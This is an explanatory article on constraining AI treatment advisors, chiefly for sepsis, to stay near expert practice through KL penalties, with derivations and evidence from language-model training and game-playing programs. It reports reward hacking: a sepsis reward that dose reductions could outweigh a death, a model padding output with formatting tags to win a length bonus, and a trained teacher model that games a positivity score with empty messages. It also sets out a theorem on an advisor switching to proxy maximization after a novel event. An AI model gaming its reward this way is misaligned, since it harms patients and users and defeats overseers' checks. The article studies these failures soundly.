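# Should AI advisors be constrained to stay close to existing expert practice?

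## What it means for an advisor to stay close to expert practice

An AI advisor is a computer system that recommends an action to a person, who decides what to do. Its designers can keep its recommendations near what experts in the field already do, or let it recommend whatever it estimates to be best. Any rule or penalty that keeps the recommendations near expert practice is a closeness constraint. Developers of language models use one in training, and medical researchers build them into systems that recommend treatment. Much of the medical work concerns sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure that follows an infection. Zhao (2026) explains in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that sepsis suits this research because its treatment is a series of consequential decisions and hospitals hold large records of them.

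### A dose the doctor would not have chosen

Suppose a 70-year-old woman weighing 80 kilograms is in intensive care with sepsis from pneumonia. She has already received 1.5 litres of intravenous fluid. Her mean arterial pressure is 58 mm Hg, low enough to put the blood supply to her organs at risk. Her doctor has two main ways to raise it. Fluid fills the blood vessels, but excess fluid can collect in the lungs. A vasopressor, usually norepinephrine (noradrenaline in Britain), tightens the vessels but can disturb the heart's rhythm. Every hour the doctor sets a dose of each. For the next hour, the doctor plans to give another 500 ml of fluid and no vasopressor. The bedside AI recommends 100 ml of fluid and norepinephrine at 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

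The AI Clinician, a well-known sepsis advisor, gave similar advice. According to *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors actually gave. Such a system may have found a pattern across thousands of patients that no single doctor could see, or it may have mistaken a quirk of the records for an effect of the drug. The doctor cannot find out which by watching the patient, who will receive only one of the two treatments. Even the patient's survival or death would be weak evidence about one hour's dose, since 30% to 40% of patients with septic shock (sepsis with failing circulation) die, according to Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*. The AI can't settle this either, because it has only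 an estimate from past records, which would look the same on the screen whether or not it was sound.

The doctor can't look the answer up either, because the best doses for an individual patient remain unknown, as Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes wide variation in what doctors do despite decades of research. A large trial in 2026, ARISE FLUIDS, came close to testing the doctor's plan against the AI's. It compared early vasopressors with a fluid-first approach in 1,000 emergency patients at 51 hospitals. Outcomes were the same, according to MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors*. One specialist who commented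 on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal did not accept that the two approaches were equivalent, noting that more patients had died in the vasopressor group, although the difference was not statistically significant. Even equal averages would not show which treatment is better for the woman, since some patients may do better on fluid and others on vasopressors. Designers hope an AI can tell these patients apart.

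### Policies, rewards and departures

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. In many sepsis models, the situation is a summary of the patient's measurements, and the action is one of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The reference policy is the one designers keep an advisor close to, and it is usually a model of what experts do. Researchers estimate this model from how often clinicians chose each combination for patients in a similar state. The overall frequencies in *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* give a rough idea of such a model. Clinicians gave neither treatment about 25% of the time and gave no vasopressors about 85% of the time. Every AI policy in the paper's comparison withheld treatment less often than the clinicians did.

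A departure is a recommendation that differs from what experts would usually do in the same situation. Experts differ among themselves, so whether advice counts as a departure depends on whether it is compared with one typical choice or with the whole range. One example is vasopressin, a second vasopressor that doctors add when norepinephrine is not enough. In the OVISS study, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a model to choose when to add it. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that the model recommended starting at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, whereas clinicians had started at 0.37. That is a departure from what the typical doctor does. But Peltan and colleagues chose thresholds of 0.1 and 0.4 for their trial because both lie within current usual practice, so plenty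 of doctors may already do roughly what the model recommends.

The reward is the number that an advisor's training maximizes. In sepsis, the obvious choice is a reward at the end of the record if the patient survived. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes an early model that Raghu and colleagues set up this way. One signal per patient is very little to learn from, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. Such proxy rewards only approximate what people want, so a system can maximize them in ways nobody wanted. The OVISS reward deducted 20 points for a death and added one point for a decrease in the norepinephrine dose. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) observe in *ABC'S of AI* that the small rewards can add up until they outweigh the penalty for death. If we ignore the slight discount on later rewards, 21 decreases are enough. Nobody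 involved believes that 21 dose reductions are worth a life, but each number looked sensible when the designers chose it.

### Three meanings of "expert practice"

Staying close to expert practice can mean staying close to what experts do on average, what guidelines tell them to do, or what the best experts do. Writers on medical AI often treat these as the same thing. For example, *Inference for relative sparsity* (Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie, 2026) equates the policy behind its hospital records with the standard of care, then argues that doctors will adopt advice close to that policy because such advice agrees with established guidelines. (In law, the standard of care has a further meaning, the conduct expected of a reasonably competent professional.) For the woman with sepsis, average practice, the guidelines and the best experts' practice differ.

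Her doctor is following the most common practice in an international survey of 100 physicians cited in TrialX's *Early vasopressors in sepsis*, which is to give a first dose of 1,000 ml of fluid followed by doses of 500 ml. The main international guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), suggests at least 30 ml per kilogram in the first three hours. That is 2.4 litres for her, so the AI's 100 ml would fall well short. The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, which helped fund that guideline, suggests *up to* 30 ml per kilogram in its own guideline, and under that wording the AI's smaller amount is acceptable. No trial has compared different starting volumes, and Prescott and colleagues grade the certainty of their evidence as low.

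Average practice also differs from guidance on how high to raise her blood pressure. For patients aged 65 or older, the international guideline now suggests a target of 60 to 65 mm Hg. In a trial that compared this range with usual care, patients who received usual care averaged 73. An advisor that imitated their doctors would aim well above the guideline's target.

It is harder to establish what the best experts do. Identifying them would require comparing doctors' results, adjusted for how ill their patients were, and hospital records make that difficult. The guideline panel is a partial substitute, because Prescott and colleagues report some of the panelists' own practices separately from their recommendations. If the doctor starts norepinephrine, the panel suggests giving it at first through an ordinary vein, without waiting for a central line. Of the panelists, 86.6% do this at least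 sometimes, while the rest don't follow their own panel's suggestion. Those who do it disagree about how long it may continue. So even if designers could agree on which experts to imitate, those experts might differ in what they do.

The three are also less independent than they look. The previous edition of the guideline put the threshold for adding vasopressin at 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* traces this range to expert practice rather than randomized evidence. An advisor that conforms to such a rule is therefore indirectly following doctors' habits.

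### Forms of the constraint

Designers have several ways to keep an advisor close:

- They can copy experts, fitting a model to clinicians' past choices and building the advice from it, as in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025), which tests the approach on records of 11,482 sepsis patients.
- They can apply a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the advisor's probabilities lie from those of the reference policy.
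- They can limit the advisor to actions found in the records, ruling out any dose that clinicians rarely or never gave to similar patients.
- They can require conformity to guidelines, the aim of the tools surveyed in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, SEP-1 being a measure of sepsis care on which American hospitals report.

Copying, the KL penalty and the limit to recorded actions all normally use average practice as their reference. For an advisor to stay close to the best experts instead, its designers must first choose whose records it learns from. The strength of a KL penalty can be adjusted. At zero, the penalty doesn't constrain the advisor, and as it grows without limit, the advisor becomes a copy of the reference. A limit to recorded actions lets the advisor prefer a minority practice if enough doctors have tried it. *From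 Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports three measures of how close an advisor stays to clinicians: how often it picks the clinician's action, the probability it assigns to that action, and the KL divergence.

### The reasons for closeness, and the reason against

The technical case for closeness starts with the reward, which may be only a proxy for the patient's interest. A system that maximizes a proxy without restraint will tend to exploit the places where it differs from that interest. Doctors' habits hold some knowledge that the reward leaves out. The choice of reward also changes the advice. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026), rewards based on outcomes were associated with more aggressive treatment than a reward learned from clinical notes. The norepinephrine on the woman's screen could therefore reflect how someone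 weighted a formula. A closeness constraint does not correct the formula, but it limits how far the formula can move the advice from what doctors usually do.

Another reason to stay close to expert practice is that departures from it are harder to evaluate. Researchers can rarely try a new policy on patients first, so they use off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well the policy would do from records of decisions made under a different one. The further the policy moves from practice, the fewer patients in the records received anything like what it recommends. Zhao therefore treats distance from past practice as a sign of how much of the proposed treatment remains untested. A departure may still be good, but researchers can't establish that from the records.

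Closeness may also help doctors to accept the advice. An advisor gains nothing by making unusual recommendations that doctors will reject. Weisenthal and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, which limits the number of patient characteristics that the new policy weighs differently from current practice, so that a doctor can see what has changed. However, they analyse records rather than doctors' reactions, so they assume the effect on adoption rather than test it.

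The remaining reason is legal exposure. If a patient dies after receiving a conventional dose, the doctor can point to colleagues who would have done the same, whereas a decision to follow an unusual recommendation is harder to defend. Following convention therefore protects the doctor and the hospital, but it protects the patient only to the extent that the convention is sound.

These reasons do not all favour the same constraint. A designer worried about evidence wants the advisor to stay near recorded practice, because that is where the data are, while one worried about liability may prefer the guideline. For the woman's blood pressure, a target in the low seventies would be easiest to evaluate, though 60 to 65 would be easiest to defend.

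The main argument against staying close to expert practice is that the practice is often wrong, and an advisor tied to it will repeat its mistakes. In a meta-analysis of patients aged 65 or older, Prescott and colleagues found that lower blood pressure targets cut the risk of death by about 11% (95% confidence interval 2% to 19%), and they rated the certainty of that estimate as high. Doctors who kept pressures at 73 were probably doing some harm, and a system that simply copied them would do the same, because it would take no account of how the patients fared. Guidelines can also be wrong. *Evidence-based fluid resuscitation of the septic HFpEF patient* reports criticism of a guideline to give 30 ml per kilogram with no exception for people with heart failure. The 2026 edition advises doctors to consider the individual patient, although its panel cites an analysis in which patients with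 heart failure did worse when they received less than that amount.

Wide variation in practice also suggests that experts are sometimes wrong. Peltan and colleagues designed their vasopressin trial to detect a fall in the death rate from 33.0% to 27.6% between two thresholds that doctors already use. If a difference of that size exists, many doctors are using the worse threshold today. This doesn't show that the AI's advice for the woman is an improvement. We can know that practice is wrong in places without knowing where, and an advisor with a faulty reward may depart from practice exactly where practice was right.

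### Advice is not action

The AI at the woman's bedside can recommend a dose but cannot operate the pump. Zhao separates systems that support a clinician from systems that control a device, and argues that a system should need more evidence the more immediate and irreversible its actions are. On that view, an advisor needs less restraint than an automatic controller because the doctor can refuse a bad dose. How much less depends on how well doctors distinguish good recommendations from bad ones. A doctor who accepts whatever the AI recommends won't catch its errors, while one who rejects everything unfamiliar will also block improvements.

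The doctor's presence also means that the constraint applies to the AI's advice rather than to the treatment. Clinicians accept, modify, delay or ignore what an advisor recommends, so the treatment comes from what Zhao calls a joint human–AI policy. The woman's doctor might compromise on 300 ml of fluid and half the norepinephrine, a combination that neither of them proposed and that the constraint on the AI does not cover. Festor and colleagues separated advice from action in an experiment with 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward. They asked each physician how far they agreed with the AI's dose and, separately, whether they would stop it if a machine were about to give it automatically. A physician who thinks a dose is mistaken but not dangerous can keep it from the patient by not following the AI's advice, but would have to step in to stop an automatic system from giving it.

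## How a KL penalty holds a policy near a reference

Under a KL penalty, an advisor can still depart from what doctors usually do, but it recommends something unusual only when the estimated benefit outweighs the penalty. A short calculation gives the resulting policy, and a few more lines give a limit on how much better or worse that policy can do than the doctors it stays close to.

### The objective and its solution

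Consider one decision, such as the next hour's treatment for the woman with sepsis. The reference policy gives each action a probability π₀(a), and the designers have an estimate r(a) of the reward for choosing it. They look for the new probabilities π(a) that maximize

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where Σ means a sum over all the actions. The first term is the expected reward. The second is the penalty, in which β is a positive number that the designers choose and

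KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / π₀(a)).

For each action, the logarithm measures how much more likely the action is under the new policy than under the reference, and the sum weights this value by how often the new policy takes the action. The total, measured in nats, is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that exactly one policy maximizes J:

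p(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) over all the actions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why p is best, rearrange its formula to r(a) = β ln(p(a)/π₀(a)) + β ln Z and put this in place of the reward in J. The terms in π₀ cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ p).

Z does not depend on π, so the only way to raise J is to shrink the divergence from p, which is zero when π equals p.

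The new policy multiplies each action's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. β sets how steeply the factor grows. If one treatment's estimated reward exceeds another's by β, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of e, about 2.7. An advantage of 2.3β raises them tenfold. A very large β brings all the factors close to one, so the policy barely changes. With β near zero, the advisor almost always chooses the available action with the highest estimated reward. Because β is measured on the same scale as the reward, a team that doubles every reward must also double β to get the same policy.

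An action with reference probability zero stays at zero, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. The divergence also rules the action out, since giving it any probability would make the ratio π(a)/π₀(a) infinite. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) note in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that any finite limit on the divergence also excludes such actions. Language model developers rarely encounter a true zero, because the model gives every possible word at least a tiny probability. But a medical team that estimates the reference by counting past choices can easily encounter one. Its advisor will then never recommend a dose that no doctor in the records gave, however good the dose might be.

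The KL penalty is much smaller for abandoning a common treatment than for adopting a rare one. Suppose doctors choose some treatment 70% of the time, and the advisor never recommends it but keeps the others in their old proportions. The divergence is only 1.2 nats. If the advisor instead always recommends a treatment that doctors choose once in a thousand cases, the divergence is 6.9 nats. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, regard this asymmetry as the feature of KL that favors safety, because outcomes that are very unlikely under the reference tend to stay very unlikely. They also prove that this protection can fail when the reference is a learned imitation.

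This hour's dose also affects the patient's condition in the next hour. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues, 2020) applies the penalty at every step. The solution has the same form, but an action's long-run value, net of later penalties, replaces its immediate reward. Both versions assume that the doctor follows the advice in full.

### Four treatments

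Suppose that doctors choose among treatments A, B, C and D, and that the estimated reward for D, the rarest, is a gross overestimate.

| Treatment | Reference probability | Estimated reward | New probability at β = 1 | New probability at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0 | 0.558 | 0.085 |
| B | 0.249 | 0.5 | 0.327 | 0.223 |
| C | 0.050 | 1 | 0.108 | 0.331 |
| D | 0.001 | 2 | 0.006 | 0.361 |

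At β = 1, the formula multiplies the four reference probabilities by 1, 1.65, 2.72 and 7.39. Dividing the products by their sum, 1.254, gives the new probabilities. D, the mistaken treatment, becomes about six times as likely but remains very rare, so the error has little effect on the recommendations. At β = 0.25, the multipliers are 1, 7.4, 54.6 and 2,981, and D becomes the most likely recommendation.

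How much this matters depends on D's true reward. Suppose it is −2 and the other three estimates are correct. Doctors' practice then earns a true average of 0.17. The advisor earns 0.26 at β = 1 and 0.33 at β = 0.5, because it has moved patients from A to B and C, but at β = 0.25 it earns −0.28. Loosening the constraint helps at first and then does harm, but the designers would see no warning because the *estimated* average rises throughout, from 0.18 under the reference to 1.16 at β = 0.25.

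D overtakes C, the last option ahead of it, when β falls below about 0.26. If doctors had chosen D ten times less often, at a rate of 0.0001, β would have to fall to about 0.16. Rarity therefore protects against an overestimate, but the protection grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, while the effect of the overestimate grows in direct proportion to its size.

### The limit on improvement

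The same algebra limits how much reward any policy can gain by moving a given distance from the reference. The limit assumes that rewards are sub-Gaussian with scale σ when doctors follow the reference, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In symbols, if r is the reward and μ is its average under the reference, the logarithm of the average of exp(t(r − μ)) is at most t²σ²/2 for every number t.

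We have already seen that J(π) can never exceed β ln Z. If we write t for 1/β and measure rewards from μ, this becomes

gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2

where the gain is the policy's expected reward minus μ. The inequality holds for every positive t, so we can choose the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(2 KL)/σ. Then

gain ≤ σ√(2 KL).

Aouad and colleagues give this proof for normally distributed rewards, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the sub-Gaussian form. In the four-treatment example, σ is about 0.49. The policy at β = 1 is 0.058 nats from the reference, so its estimated reward can rise by at most 0.17, and it rises by 0.11. At β = 0.25, the distance is 2.55 nats, the limit is 1.11 and the rise is 0.99.

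If the reward is good, the formula caps the benefit of moving away from the reference. Half a nat allows an improvement of at most σ, two nats at most 2σ and eight nats at most 4σ, so doubling the possible gain requires four times the distance. Mroueh points out that a cleverer algorithm can't beat this rate. Faster gains are possible only if the reward has heavier tails, meaning that the reference occasionally does something far better than its average.

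The formula also limits the harm a bad reward can do. The proof holds however the policy was produced, so we can apply it to the true reward with its sign reversed. However wrong the estimates were, patients' true average outcome can't fall by more than σ√(2 KL), where σ now describes how true outcomes vary under doctors' practice. But this σ must cover rare disasters as well as ordinary variation, so if a treatment that doctors almost never give is catastrophic, σ is large and the guarantee is weak.

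When the true reward has the same scale in both directions, the caps on loss and gain are equal. A hospital that keeps its advisor close enough to rule out a loss of more than 0.2 also rules out a gain of more than 0.2. Whether to accept that depends on how likely the reward used in training is to be wrong, which the formula does not give.

### Over-optimized rewards in language models

Most experience with KL penalties comes from language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers start with a model that has learned to imitate written demonstrations, which becomes the reference. People then compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will like. The developers then adjust the language model to score well on the reward model. The KL penalty limits how far this training can exploit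 the reward model's errors.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of what happens when a policy is optimized without much restraint. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimized against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

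The gold reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the proxy reward kept climbing. The experiments used reinforcement learning and best-of-n, which draws n answers from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For best-of-n, the gold reward fit a formula with a gain proportional to the square root of the KL divergence minus a loss proportional to the divergence itself. That curve peaks at a quarter of the divergence at which the loss cancels the gain. The formula was chosen from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it held when n was extended to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data both raised the gold reward, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

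Gao and colleagues found less encouraging results for the penalty itself. At a given distance from the reference, a policy trained with a KL penalty had a higher proxy score than one trained without it, but no better gold score. The penalty acted like early stopping, leaving the policy at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against distance. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds generally, designers could get much the same protection by ending training early, provided they knew when to stop. They usually don't, because nobody can observe the gold reward outside such an experiment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a curve of the same kind also fits methods that train no separate reward model, so removing the proxy network does not remove the problem.

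Aouad and colleagues return to the question of when to stop, using newer models and a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters. They show that the number of comparisons used to train the proxy also limits the gain. In their model, the gain is at most σ√(2K) or σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), whichever is smaller, where K is the limit on the divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Raising K above ln(1 + 2pM) brings no more true improvement and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Because this threshold grows logarithmically with M, a hundredfold increase in comparisons justifies only about 4.6 more nats of divergence.

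To test this, they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward each could reach. The predicted curve explained about 95% to 99% of the variation, but for the smallest proxies, a formula using ln M instead of √(ln M) fit about equally well. The theory also assumes independent, normally distributed rewards, and the preferences came from a model rather than people. The numbers should not be used to set the constraint on a medical advisor. A more widely applicable point is that a team with little data has little basis for moving far from existing practice, and that collecting somewhat more data changes this only slightly.

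### Why some reasoning models dropped the penalty

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all the leading language models relied on KL regularization. That changed as developers began to train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The reward for these problems is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no learned reward model.

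Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the clearest reason for removing the penalty when a program checks the answers. A learned reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, which came from the reference, so the policy has to stay close to the reference. A program that checks answers is equally accurate however far the policy moves. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model during training.

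*DAPO* (2025), a widely copied recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes the KL penalty on different grounds. Its developers argue that a model learning to reason at length must end up far from where it started, so restricting the distance is unnecessary. Their model scored 50 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, against 30 for their starting recipe. They break down the improvement by technique but don't list the penalty's removal, so the result doesn't show what the removal contributed. *UloRL* (2025) also removes the penalty, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO's objective, without a KL term, as its default.

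Other teams found they needed the penalty, at least part of the time. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training without it easily collapsed, and setting β to just 0.0001 solved the problem. The team also added a checkable bonus for length to discourage empty reasoning, and the model exploited it by adding extra formatting tags. Checking answers with a program avoids the errors of a learned reward model, but the people who write the rules can still make mistakes.

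Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, a report from NVIDIA, kept β at 0.0001 but periodically reset the reference. They observed that with a fixed reference, the penalty comes to dominate as the model improves, until it blocks further learning. Whenever progress stalled or scores dropped, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model. In one case, performance on coding problems fell sharply and recovered after a reset. Over the whole training, scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles compared with the starting model. The team also reset the optimizer's internal state each time and sometimes changed other settings, so the new reference may not account for all of the improvement. *Scaling Up RL* suggests that training recipes differ because the case for removing the penalty mostly concerns raw models that have not yet learned to reason, whereas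 NVIDIA's team started from a model that already could and so had more ability to lose by drifting.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained a trillion-parameter model in a different order. They used a KL penalty in the first stage, when they were training a raw model and instability was the main danger. They then retrained the raw model on shortened versions of the resulting solutions, and after that removed the penalty, judging that it would needlessly restrict exploration from such a strong starting point. The two teams give opposite advice about when a good starting point calls for a penalty, and neither ran the comparison that would settle it.

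Too strong a penalty can also cause problems. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared β = 0.001 with β = 0.04 in a small test on satellite images. The weaker penalty did better on three of four measures, by 0.7 to 2.4 points. During training with the stronger penalty, the model produced long and often nonsensical answers for about 200 steps.

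Researchers also disagree about how the penalty affects the variety of a model's solutions. After training on checkable problems, models often give the right answer more reliably on a single try, but are sometimes less likely than the model they started from to find it at least once in many tries. Dymetman traces this to the all-or-nothing reward. Without a penalty, a model that always repeats one correct solution scores as well as a model that uses every correct solution. With a penalty, as β approaches zero, the ideal policy approaches the reference with its wrong answers removed and its right ones in their original proportions. Real models can't represent that policy exactly, and in practice a very small β tends to push them towards a handful of solutions. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) instead blames the penalty's direction, and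 argues that KL(π ‖ π₀) confines a model to what the reference already does. It proposes using KL(π₀ ‖ π), which penalises a model heavily for abandoning what the reference does but only lightly for adding something new.

This bears less on a medical advisor than the shared name suggests. These developers kept a KL term to stabilise training, while the designers of a sepsis advisor would want it to keep the final recommendations near what doctors do. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and β = 0.0001, the formula multiplies the odds in favour of correct answers by e to the power of 10,000, so the penalty puts practically no limit on where training may end. A team that resets the reference has given up closeness to the original model altogether.

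The argument for removing the penalty doesn't apply here either. No program can check whether 100 ml of fluid was the right dose for the woman, because the records show only what happened to patients after the doses they received. The reward for any other dose is an estimate, and it is least reliable for doses doctors rarely gave. Liu and colleagues say the penalty is useful in this situation.

### Search held close to human play

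Games offer a cleaner test of moderate closeness, because winning is the real goal and researchers can run as many games as they like. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), Jacob, Wu and colleagues wanted programs that played both well and like people. Programs that learn by imitating human games are usually weaker than the strong players they copy, while those that learn by playing against themselves are stronger than any human but make moves that people find hard to understand. They took an imitating program as the reference and added search, which looks ahead to see where moves lead. A KL term kept the search near the reference.

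Experiments in chess and Go varied a setting that controls how closely the search follows the reference, and measured how often the program's top move matched the human player's.

| Players predicted | Imitation alone | Best setting | Loosest setting tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rating 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rating 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rating 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
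| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

With a moderate constraint, the program predicted human moves slightly better than pure imitation, and at some settings it also won more than 90% of its games against the imitator. The benefit was largest for the strongest chess players. Jacob and colleagues suggest that strong players plan further ahead, so a program that also looks ahead resembles them more than one that only copies their moves. With the loosest constraint, the program was less human-like than the imitator in every row of the results table.

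They then turned to Diplomacy, a game in which seven players choose their moves simultaneously and succeed partly by cooperating. Their new algorithm, piKL-hedge, uses the expected score minus λ times the KL divergence as its objective, so λ corresponds to β. At λ = 0.1 it predicted human moves about as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much as the imitator. At λ = 0.001 it scored about 5% higher than unconstrained search and predicted human moves about 6% better. In games among a mixed pool of eight programs, piKL-hedge averaged 32.9% of the points, unconstrained search 31.3% and the imitator 7.9%. The gap between the top two is small enough to be chance, but the constraint clearly didn't lower the program's score. Players do well partly by anticipating each other, and a program that stays near human habits may fit in better with opponents who share them.

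The games therefore show that staying closer to human play doesn't always reduce performance. A policy that copied human play was too close to it, unconstrained search was too far from it by at least one measure, and settings in between improved on both. But the researchers found those settings by trying several and counting the results over hundreds of games. The designers of the woman's advisor would have to choose β without being able to replay her treatment.

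## When closeness to a reference does not prevent harm

Even a well-chosen β protects patients only if the penalty measures the right distance. The reference is usually a statistical model of doctors, and that model can be wrong. The policy can also become useless or harmful while the divergence stays small.

### An imitation of experts is not the experts

The experts, the model that imitates them, and the advisor each have a separate policy. Training the imitator makes KL(experts ‖ imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(advisor ‖ imitator) small, but safety depends on KL(advisor ‖ experts). Designers can't compute that from demonstrations, as *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) notes, because they have only a sample of the experts' actions, not the experts' probabilities.

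Cohen and colleagues show that KL divergence does not work like ordinary distance. The advisor and the experts can each have a small divergence from the imitator while the advisor's divergence from the experts is large. Suppose the experts never take a certain action, while the imitator and the advisor each take it with probability 0.01. The advisor's divergence from the imitator is zero, and the experts' divergence from the imitator is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. But the advisor's divergence from the experts is infinite, because the advisor sometimes takes an action that the experts never take.

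Even a well-trained imitator can make this kind of error. In a situation unlike any in its records, it has little basis for ruling actions out, so it should give some probability to many of them, including some that no expert would take. Sampling from the imitator would rarely produce those actions, but an optimizer raises the probability of whichever action earns the most reward. Suppose the woman's measurements are unlike any earlier patient's, and the reference model spreads its probability evenly over the 25 dose combinations. The advisor can then recommend any one of them with probability 1 at a KL divergence of ln 25, or about 3.2 nats, from the reference model, even if real doctors would never give her that combination.

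Cohen and colleagues prove a strong version of this for an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the experts behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Every hypothesis that fits the records has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts that the experts will pursue the proxy reward almost as effectively as possible. The twin's program is longer, because it must specify the event, the reward and a search for good actions. If it is Δ bits longer, the twin starts with 2^−Δ of the original's weight and keeps that share until the event occurs, because both fit the records equally well. The advisor can then switch to maximizing the proxy while diverging from the imitator by at most Δ bits in total. Δ is small if the event and the reward are simple to describe.

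More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and it does so extremely slowly. The complexity of the simplest such event eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to what happens to companies developing self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. The advisor can also wait, imitating the experts without penalty until something new happens.

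The theorem does not directly apply to hospitals. Nobody can run the idealized imitator, and the proof shows only that a harmful policy can fit within the budget, not that training would find it. The result also matters only if maximizing the proxy is harmful, which Cohen and colleagues assume based on earlier work.

Real neural networks can also have the opposite fault and make the reference too strict in unfamiliar situations. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate demonstrations of movement tasks, some of them with a robotic hand. The networks' estimated uncertainty about the expert's action shrank far from the demonstrations, when it should have grown. If the reference is a normal distribution, the penalty for a given difference from its average action is inversely proportional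 to the square of its standard deviation, so a tenfold drop in the standard deviation makes the penalty a hundred times larger. This pulls the policy towards actions that no expert demonstrated. Using a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from the data fixed the problem and improved performance. Because a learned reference can be too permissive in one unfamiliar situation and too strict in another, no single value of β corrects both faults.

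### A teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested whether an actual language model would exploit its reference by training one to play a teacher in a written conversation. An open model, Mixtral 8x7B, played the student and also served as the teacher's reference policy. After each of the student's replies, another program rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the teacher's reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers built a hard limit into the teacher's network instead of using a penalty, so its total KL divergence from the reference over the conversation could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

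The teachers began sending empty messages. The student tended to send nothing back, which the rating program scored as neutral (0.5), and these empty exchanges were so short that many fit into one conversation. With 20 nats, the conversation settled into mutual silence, and the teacher switched from double to single spacing, which made room for even more replies. With 10 nats, this happened only some of the time.

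The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. It preferred the reference model to the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of pairs, and to the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%. It also preferred the 10-nat teacher to the 20-nat one in 82.3% of pairs, so the tighter limit did reduce the damage.

A budget of 10 nats is enough to always do something that the reference does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers repeatedly say nothing in reply to a student even that often. If they are right, the trained teacher was further from real teachers than from the model of them, which the two-line proof allows.

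This was a small experiment, with six usable training runs on one task, and the result was unhelpful rather than dangerous. It also didn't test the theory's claim that behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward tends to be simple, because silence is simple whether or not it earns a high reward.

### Why the total budget matters

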